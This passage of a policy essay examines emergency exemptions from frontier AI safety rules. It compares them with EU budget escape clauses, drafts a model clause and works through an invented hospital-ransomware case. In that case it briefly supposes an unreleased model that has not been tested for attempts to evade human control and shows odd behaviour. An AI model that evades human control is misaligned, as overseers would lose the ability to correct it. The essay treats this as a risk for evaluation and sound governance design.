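Unlike a pandemic, a race between companies or states may not end. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the race with China as a central argument against AI rules in American politics. In 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The paper argues that this view limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

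The closest budget parallel to an AI race is the defence exemption, which treated a long-term threat as an exceptional circumstance. But that exemption expires in 2028. An AI race has no agreed end point, and each side's progress gives the other a new reason to hurry.

So far, though, American politicians have used the argument mostly to repeal rules or prevent new ones, which requires no emergency exemption. The argument is also compatible with some checks. The same executive order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

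The argument is also weaker if the rival has rules of its own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before making them public.

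But these rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require evaluations for catastrophic risks. So an American developer could still argue that Chinese competitors avoid some of the most demanding tests, but not that they can release such models to the public without any prior check.

### Why AI exemptions may be easier to contain, and sometimes necessary

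The general escape clause covered 27 governments and every kind of spending. The heaviest AI duties fall on a small number of developers, so a regulator with enough staff could examine each request separately. Staffing could be a serious obstacle, since Sexton considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, too small for systematic assessments. With so few developers, a single exemption may also cover a large part of frontier AI.

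An AI exemption can be limited to one model and one use. In a budget, money saved on one programme can pay for another, so a government can partly get around a restriction to defence or energy. A developer can control more directly who uses a model and for what. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three levels of access to AI with cyber capabilities:

- Developers promote wide use of lower-risk capabilities, particularly among organisations that defend important systems.
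- They manage access to medium-risk capabilities by checking who the users are and controlling what they can do.
- They deny the highest-risk capabilities to everyone except a few carefully vetted defenders.

Other defenders can still benefit at the strictest level. In one proposed scheme, the operator of a very capable system keeps it under tight control and uses it to test other organisations' security, so they learn about their weaknesses without getting the model.

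Anthropic already grants this narrow kind of exemption from its own rules. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals do legitimate work without certain cyber misuse safeguards that still apply to other users. A verified user could still misuse the access or lose control of an account, so the exemption's limits need monitoring.

Refusing access also carries risks, because attackers may use openly available models, steal a better one or develop their own. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become more vulnerable because they lack capabilities that their attackers have. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

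Suppose an epidemic kills 200 people a day and a new model would help doctors prevent a tenth of those deaths. Waiting 30 days to use it would then lead to 600 preventable deaths. This is a strong argument for speed, but it assumes that the model works, which doctors would learn from testing. Project Glasswing is likewise good evidence for giving selected users early access, but much weaker evidence for letting a developer skip evaluations, because Anthropic limited the number of users and describes no reduction in testing.

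### What one case can prove

The general escape clause ended and the excessive deficit procedures resumed, which contradicts the strongest version of the argument, that exemptions inevitably become permanent. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that ten states were in the procedure in November 2026. Eight of those procedures were on hold, but the Council's recommendations still bound the states involved. The Commission recommended that the Council formally find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action.

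Enforcement is still uneven. On the same day, the Commission found that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion, but it put off a procedure because the forecasts for 2026 were uncertain, according to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026). It had also cited uncertainty when it declined to open procedures in 2021 and 2022. The general clause was active then but not in 2026, so it can't fully explain this caution.

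The low demand for the energy option is evidence that governments don't take every exemption available to them, though most had little to gain from this one.

The record is also too short to estimate how often exemptions start. The general clause was inactive at the beginning of 12 years, from 2012 to 2020 and from 2024 to 2026, and the EU activated it in one of them. If every year had the same independent chance of activation, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 0.2% to 38%, or from once in 500 years to once every two or three years. The clause's activation has ended only once. The defence exemptions add less information than the same number of independent cases would, because they followed a single joint invitation. The general clause is also not a randomly chosen case, since a clause that stays active for years attracts more attention than one that ends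 quietly.

Several other causes could explain the same events. The shocks came close together, which would have produced a series of exemptions even if precedent had no effect. The Pact was also weak before 2020, as the disputes of 2003 and 2016 showed, and Euractiv notes that France and Italy regularly exceed the 3% limit. Some of the later overspending had little to do with exemptions. In June 2026 the Board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, said budgets for 2027 should tighten by 0.5% of GDP but were set to loosen by 0.2%, and that the defence exemption explained only a small part of the gap. By November, the Commission expected a mild tightening.

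Separating these causes would require comparing many rules, with and without escape clauses, and accounting for how strictly the authorities enforced each rule beforehand. Gbohoui and Medas collected examples from several countries but did not make this comparison.

If the Pact's earlier weakness explains most of what happened, AI rules may prove similarly weak even without an exemption. Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models and of California's law began only in 2026, so neither has a long record of penalties that would lead developers to expect enforcement in a crisis. A regulator that wants to spare a developer may take no action, and the public might never learn that it chose not to act.

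## How to write an emergency exemption from frontier AI safety rules

A written exemption, unlike quiet inaction, gives outsiders something to examine. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices involved in drafting one: how much evidence the applicant must show, who decides, how long the exemption lasts, how rigid the test is, and whether relief is automatic. The record of the EU's budget rules favours particular choices in an emergency.

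Suppose a law requires developers to finish a set of evaluations before giving a new model to anyone outside the company. An emergency clause in that law could read as follows:

1. *Trigger.* An emergency is causing serious harm, or a specific threat is about to. The model would substantially reduce that harm, but would arrive too late if the developer performed the duty first.
2. *Decision.* A standing panel of five experts decides by majority, after hearing a public advocate who argues against the request. Nobody with a stake in the developer, or in an organisation that wants the model, may take part. The chair alone may grant the first 72 hours.
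3. *Coverage.* The order names the model, its users, the permitted use and each duty it lifts.
4. *Minimum duties.* No order may lift the duties to protect the model's weights, report incidents, log use and keep the ability to cut off access.
5. *Term.* The exemption ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it. Existing users then have up to 14 days to wind down.
6. *Renewal.* Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires new evidence. The first needs four votes and any later one needs five. A developer that reapplies over the same emergency starts at the level it had reached.
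7. *New purposes.* A new use, user group or reason needs a new application. No other emergency law may lift these duties.
8. *Publication.* The panel publishes the order, its reasons and the vote within seven days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
9. *Catch-up.* The developer finishes the postponed work by a date in the order, even if the emergency ends first. An outside reviewer reports on the exemption within six months of its end.

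### A trigger with a causal link

The general escape clause stayed active for 2023 "although the conditions for applying the clause were no longer met", as Niels Thygesen of the European Fiscal Board (2023) put it. The 2026 energy exemption responded to a real rise in prices, but insulating schools would bring little quick relief.

The draft therefore allows an exemption only if there is an emergency and lifting the particular duty would help. Germany's constitutional judges required a similar link between an emergency and the borrowing meant to address it. The test of delay also matters, because a developer that could finish its evaluation in a week by assigning more staff doesn't need an exemption.

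Legislators could define the emergency with a number, such as a count of hospitals out of action, or with a description. The IMF's economists preferred numbers where possible. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) considered a threshold of 1,000 deaths in *The Emergency Constitution*, a proposal for limiting emergency powers after terrorist attacks, but preferred a description that the legislature would have to apply within days. A description suits AI better because nobody can list in advance the emergencies in which a model might help.

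Ackerman also required an actual attack before a government could declare an emergency. Security services always report serious threats and keep their evidence secret, so a government could declare an emergency over a "clear and present danger" at almost any time. But waiting for harm to occur can make it worse. In March 2020 the Commission was right to act on an expected downturn, and a model that repairs a software flaw is most useful before criminals exploit the flaw. The draft therefore accepts a specific threat, even though the panel may misjudge some threats. A general forecast that attacks will become more common would not qualify.

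### A decider who does not benefit

The Council's ministers vote on exemptions they may need themselves. The Roman Republic avoided this conflict of interest. In a crisis, its two chief executives, the consuls, could appoint a dictator for up to six months, but neither could appoint himself. According to Ackerman, Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed past the six-month limit.

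A regulator has the expertise to judge an AI exemption but may belong to a government that wants to use the model. A court is more independent but would need time to learn the technical facts. A standing panel is a compromise. Its members take office before any emergency, so nobody can pick them to suit a case.

The panel also needs to hear the case against an order that helps a developer. Few people have a strong reason to make that case, so the public advocate makes it.

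Independent experts may be hard to find, since many of the best-qualified people have worked for one of the few frontier developers or hope to. Conflict-of-interest rules can only partly solve this problem. The panel is also unelected, yet it would decide whether patients should wait for a model. This is less serious, because if the panel refuses an exemption, the rule that elected legislators wrote stays in force, and the legislators can still change it.

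### The ARI blueprint

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It would combine a ban on reducing the public's margin of safety with an emergency power subject to prompt judicial review. A regulator would update the minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks in regular cycles. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science had advanced, but the margin of safety could not drop below that of the previous cycle.

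The blueprint's emergency power would tighten control by letting named senior officials halt a model's development or use, order particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service. The blueprint does not describe a power to exempt developers from their duties. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

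An exemption can use much the same procedure, with a very short first period followed by an outside decision based on evidence. The draft's 72 hours come from ARI. But the end of an exemption restores the developer's duties, whereas a developer regains its freedom when ARI's order lapses.

An exemption is harder to reconcile with standards that never fall. One way is to require limits on access that make up for the missing tests, so that the margin of safety stays about the same. ARI might not accept this. In its blueprint, it favours halting development or deployment while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. That rule could prevent the use of a partly tested model even during an attack on hospitals.

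### Narrow coverage and minimum duties

Because the defence exemption covered only one kind of spending, the Commission could tell that defence spending alone did not explain Finland's deficit. Similarly, if an order names the model, the users and the duties it covers, a regulator can tell when a developer goes beyond it.

The general clause left reporting duties in force, but the reports were less useful because for three years governments had little to measure their budgets against. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission recommends a prudent fiscal policy for 2024*, in May 2023 the Commission made its first "quantified recommendations on fiscal policies" since activating the clause in March 2020. An AI exemption should therefore specify in advance what the developer must record, such as who used the model, for what, and how often it refused or failed.

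The draft protects four duties because the others depend on them. Without logs and incident reports, the panel would have no evidence for a renewal. If the developer loses control of the weights or can't cut off access, ending the exemption achieves nothing. The clause therefore rules out publishing the weights under an emergency exemption for any reason.

Minimum duties can cause delay. A hospital might refuse to let a developer log activity on systems that hold patient records. That problem is manageable, because a log can record the time, the user and the action without the patient's data. A developer with poor security would have to turn the hospital away, which is a real drawback. But a developer should have secured its weights long before the emergency, and one that hasn't would put a powerful hacking tool within reach of the criminals it wants to stop.

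### A term that ends by itself

Under the European Union's 2024 regulation, the general escape clause lapses after a year unless the Council extends it. In the United States, by contrast, those who want to end an emergency have to act. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to meet every six months to consider each declared emergency, but Cole (2004) reported in *The Priority of Morality* that it had never done so. If Congress does vote to end an emergency, the president must sign the resolution or a supermajority in both houses must support it, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*.

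A law could go further and forbid renewal after a certain point. Poland's constitution allows one type of emergency to last 90 days, plus a single extension of 60 days. Ackerman thinks this goes too far, because if the danger is still there on day 151, officials will be tempted to ignore the law, a temptation that a renewable term avoids.

Short terms can also disrupt useful work, for instance if hospital staff lose access to a model halfway through a repair. The wind-down period is meant for such cases, but it needs a fixed length. The corresponding provision in Spain's defence exemption lacks one, because it sets no final date for equipment deliveries.

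### Ackerman's rising majorities

The EU's 2024 reform did not make later renewals harder than earlier ones. Ackerman would make each renewal of emergency powers require a larger majority in the legislature:

| Stage | Support required | Votes in a chamber of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None, the executive acts alone | – |
| Next two to three months | Simple majority | 201 |
| Following two months | 60% | 240 |
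| Following two months | 70% | 280 |
| Every further two months | 80% | 320 |

Ackerman expects each vote to force a debate on whether the emergency continues. He also thinks a government that will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use its powers mildly, and that legislators who voted for the emergency at first can later refuse without looking weak. He would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees to keep legislators informed. After an emergency ends, the majority required for a new one would fall by one step every two months, so a government couldn't avoid the higher requirement by letting its powers lapse and declaring a new emergency the next day.

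South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the required majority never rises above 60%. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own. Under Ackerman's scheme it would have needed votes from other parties once the threshold reached 70%. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details" of his figures.

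Cole objects that 21% of legislators could end powers that the other 79% still thought necessary, which would create the same gap between law and reality that Ackerman criticises in Poland. The rising majorities also come too late to prevent much of the harm. Cole points out that most detentions of terrorism suspects, Ackerman's main example, would be over before the first 60% vote.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, worry more about how often governments would use such a scheme. Once the law has an "emergency" label, a politician can hardly tell victims' families that an attack was too small to deserve it. They add that six months of emergency powers every five years would not be very exceptional. That is a tenth of the time, which seems too much for mass detention but may be tolerable for giving a few security teams early access to a model.

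In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, a response to Ackerman's later book on emergency powers, Vermeule (2006) makes a more basic objection. If politicians are as ready to exploit fear as Ackerman says, it is hard to see why they would pass a law that restrains them. Posner and Vermeule (2013), in *Inside or Outside the System?*, criticise other legal scholars for similarly assuming that officials are selfish when describing a problem and public-spirited when proposing a solution.

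The EU's experience provides a partial answer. Governments tightened the general clause after the crisis, so politicians do sometimes bind themselves in calmer times. But they also kept the easier national clause, which Vermeule could fairly cite in his favor.

Officials can also avoid a strict clause by using another law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the US Attorney General detain foreign terrorism suspects, but required their release within seven days unless the government brought charges. Cole found that the Attorney General had still never used this power more than two years later. The government had instead detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under ordinary immigration and criminal law.

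South Africa's government did something similar in 2020. Verfassungsblog explains that it could have declared a state of emergency, which requires votes in parliament, or a state of disaster, which a minister can extend by a month at a time without a vote. It chose the state of disaster and kept it in force for more than two years. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), a majority of the Constitutional Court of South Africa dismissed an opposition party's challenge to this power. The High Court had reasoned that ordinary parliamentary oversight was enough because a state of disaster, unlike a state of emergency, doesn't permit departures from constitutional rights. The distinction is reasonable, but the government still imposed a national lockdown without ever needing a 60% vote in parliament. The draft therefore bars any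 other emergency law from lifting the same duties.

A parliament can't vote on every AI model, so the draft applies Ackerman's idea to the panel, requiring three, then four, then all five of its votes. Cole's objection applies here with almost the same numbers, since once all five votes are required, one member could end an exemption that the other four thought necessary. But a developer can end its need for an exemption by finishing the evaluation, while a government fighting terrorism has no similar way to end its need for emergency powers. Six months is usually enough to finish an evaluation, so a very high voting threshold is easier to defend for AI safety duties than for emergency powers in general.

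### New purposes, publication and catch-up

It is easier to stretch an existing exemption than to obtain a new one, as the EU's extension for the war and its widening for energy showed. Requiring a new application for each emergency removes that advantage, though it may cause a delay when one emergency turns into another, for example if criminals move from hospitals to ambulance dispatchers. The delay should be short, because the panel already knows the model and the chair can again allow 72 hours.

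Publication worked well in the budget system, where anyone could see by 2022 that output had met the Commission's test. For AI, publication might reveal defenders' tools to attackers and encourage rival developers to apply. The panel can address the first risk by withholding technical details. The second is harder to avoid, though publishing refusals as well as grants may offset it by discouraging weak claims.

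The EU's budget rules track each state's overspending in a control account, which is a useful tool for catching up later. But the account records nothing while an escape clause applies, which is when it is most needed. During an exemption, a safety regulator should keep a list of every postponed test, with a date for completing each one.

Months of harmless deployment, which Weil and colleagues mention as a possible ground for an exemption, provide little evidence about what a criminal could do with a model if its only users were hospital security teams. The developer still has to test for that before a wider release.

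The review afterwards should also examine the panel. Ackerman proposes a legislative inquest after every emergency, with an opposition chair and a public report within a year. For a single model, an outside reviewer with access to the logs would probably be enough.

### An invented case: hospitals under attack

This case is invented. Criminals have broken into the computers of 40 hospitals and locked staff out of patient records, and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere. A developer has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. It has finished testing the model for cyber misuse, but not for help with biological weapons or for attempts to evade human control. It asks for permission to give the model to 12 security teams working for the hospitals.

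On day 1, the chair allows 72 hours of use and calls the full panel. The harm is clearly real. As evidence that the model would help, the developer reports that the model took no more than two hours to find the flaw the criminals had used, while the best model on the market missed it. This is a single test run by the developer, and the panel has no time to repeat it. The missing evaluations would take 60 days, and the hospitals can't wait that long.

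The public advocate argues that a model that might evade control should be kept away from hospital networks. In response, the panel requires that the model stay on the developer's servers, that filters block questions about biology, and that a person approve every change to a hospital's systems. It then votes four to one to lift only the duty to finish the two evaluations before outside use, and sets day 60 as the deadline for both. The clause limits what the panel may lift and for how long, but the members still have to judge how to weigh an unknown risk from the model against patients who are visibly in danger.

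By day 90, only six hospitals are still locked out, and the security teams have repaired 300 of the 400 flaws the model found. The biological evaluation is complete and found nothing alarming. The other evaluation is late because the testers saw odd behaviour and wanted to investigate it. The members have to decide whether the delay reflects care or neglect. Four accept the explanation, the minimum for a renewal. They limit the renewed exemption to the teams at the six hospitals and set a new deadline of day 130.

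The developer also asks to add water companies, which fear the same criminals. The panel treats this as a new application and refuses it because nobody can identify a specific threat to those companies. If the criminals had already broken into one water company, the panel would probably have approved the request.

By day 180, the criminals are still at large but have attacked only one hospital in the past month. The remaining evaluation needs another two weeks because the developer moved some of its testers to a different product. A second renewal requires all five votes. Four members are in favour, but the fifth refuses because the developer could have finished on time. The exemption ends, and the hospitals' 14-day wind-down begins. If the developer completes the evaluation in that time and the model passes, the hospitals can keep using it under the ordinary rules.

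The refusal puts pressure on the right party, but would look terrible if the criminals struck on day 200 with the evaluation still unfinished. Legislators who find this too harsh could require four votes for every renewal, but a developer could then keep its exemption for years if four members were sympathetic to it.

A month later, a rival releases a similar model to the public after skipping some tests. The developer asks for an exemption so that it can release its own to everyone. This request does not meet the clause's trigger, because lost customers are not the kind of harm the clause covers, and releasing a second half-tested model would not undo any damage from the first.

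A request would be harder to decide if criminals began using the rival's model against hospitals. Defenders might then need a model at least as good, and the panel could exempt a release to them but not a public release. The developer could also argue that its remaining tests prevent less harm now that a comparable model is available. Even if that is true, it applies to every developer, so it is a reason to reconsider the ordinary rule.

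### Alternatives to an exemption clause

There is a reasonable case for having no exemption. Ackerman concedes that a clause invites claims ("If you build it, they will come"). In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a powerful model without describing any waiver. In a true catastrophe, officials could also break the rule openly and ask the public to approve afterwards, an idea Ackerman attributes to the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet. This would leave no legal precedent for later governments to stretch. Ackerman rejects the idea because he fears that lawbreaking will spread once officials treat it as a virtue.

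With AI, officials would be more likely to quietly ignore the breach, much as the Council let France and Germany off in 2003. Having no clause would also favour reckless developers over careful ones, because a company that takes the law seriously would withhold its model from the hospitals.

The advantage of broad executive discretion is speed. According to a critical review for the Mises Institute, Posner and Vermeule's book *The Executive Unbound* argues that legislatures debate too long and produce general rules when an emergency calls for immediate action. No drafter can foresee every crisis, and even the draft clause lets one person decide for the first 72 hours. But ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Officials with equally broad power to grant exemptions could favour the developers they like, and rivals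 would have no published test to cite in a challenge.

The third alternative is to build a fast track into the ordinary rules. Weil and colleagues recommend tiered requirements, under which some developers or models face only part of the duties. A law could also tier access, for example by letting up to 20 approved security teams use a model on the developer's servers after a ten-day screening and requiring full evaluation only before wider release. Nobody would have to declare an emergency, and every developer could use the same route. This is close to the "narrow but constant power" that Tribe and Gudridge think the fight against terrorism may require.

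A fast track can also become routine, because developers would press for more approved users and shorter screening, often for good reasons, until most releases went through it. It needs testers ready to start at any time, who must be paid even in years without an emergency. Some emergencies would still need an exemption, since even ten days might have been too long in the hospital case. But a legislature that can pass only one of the two should probably choose the fast track, because it could let defenders repair their systems before an attack.
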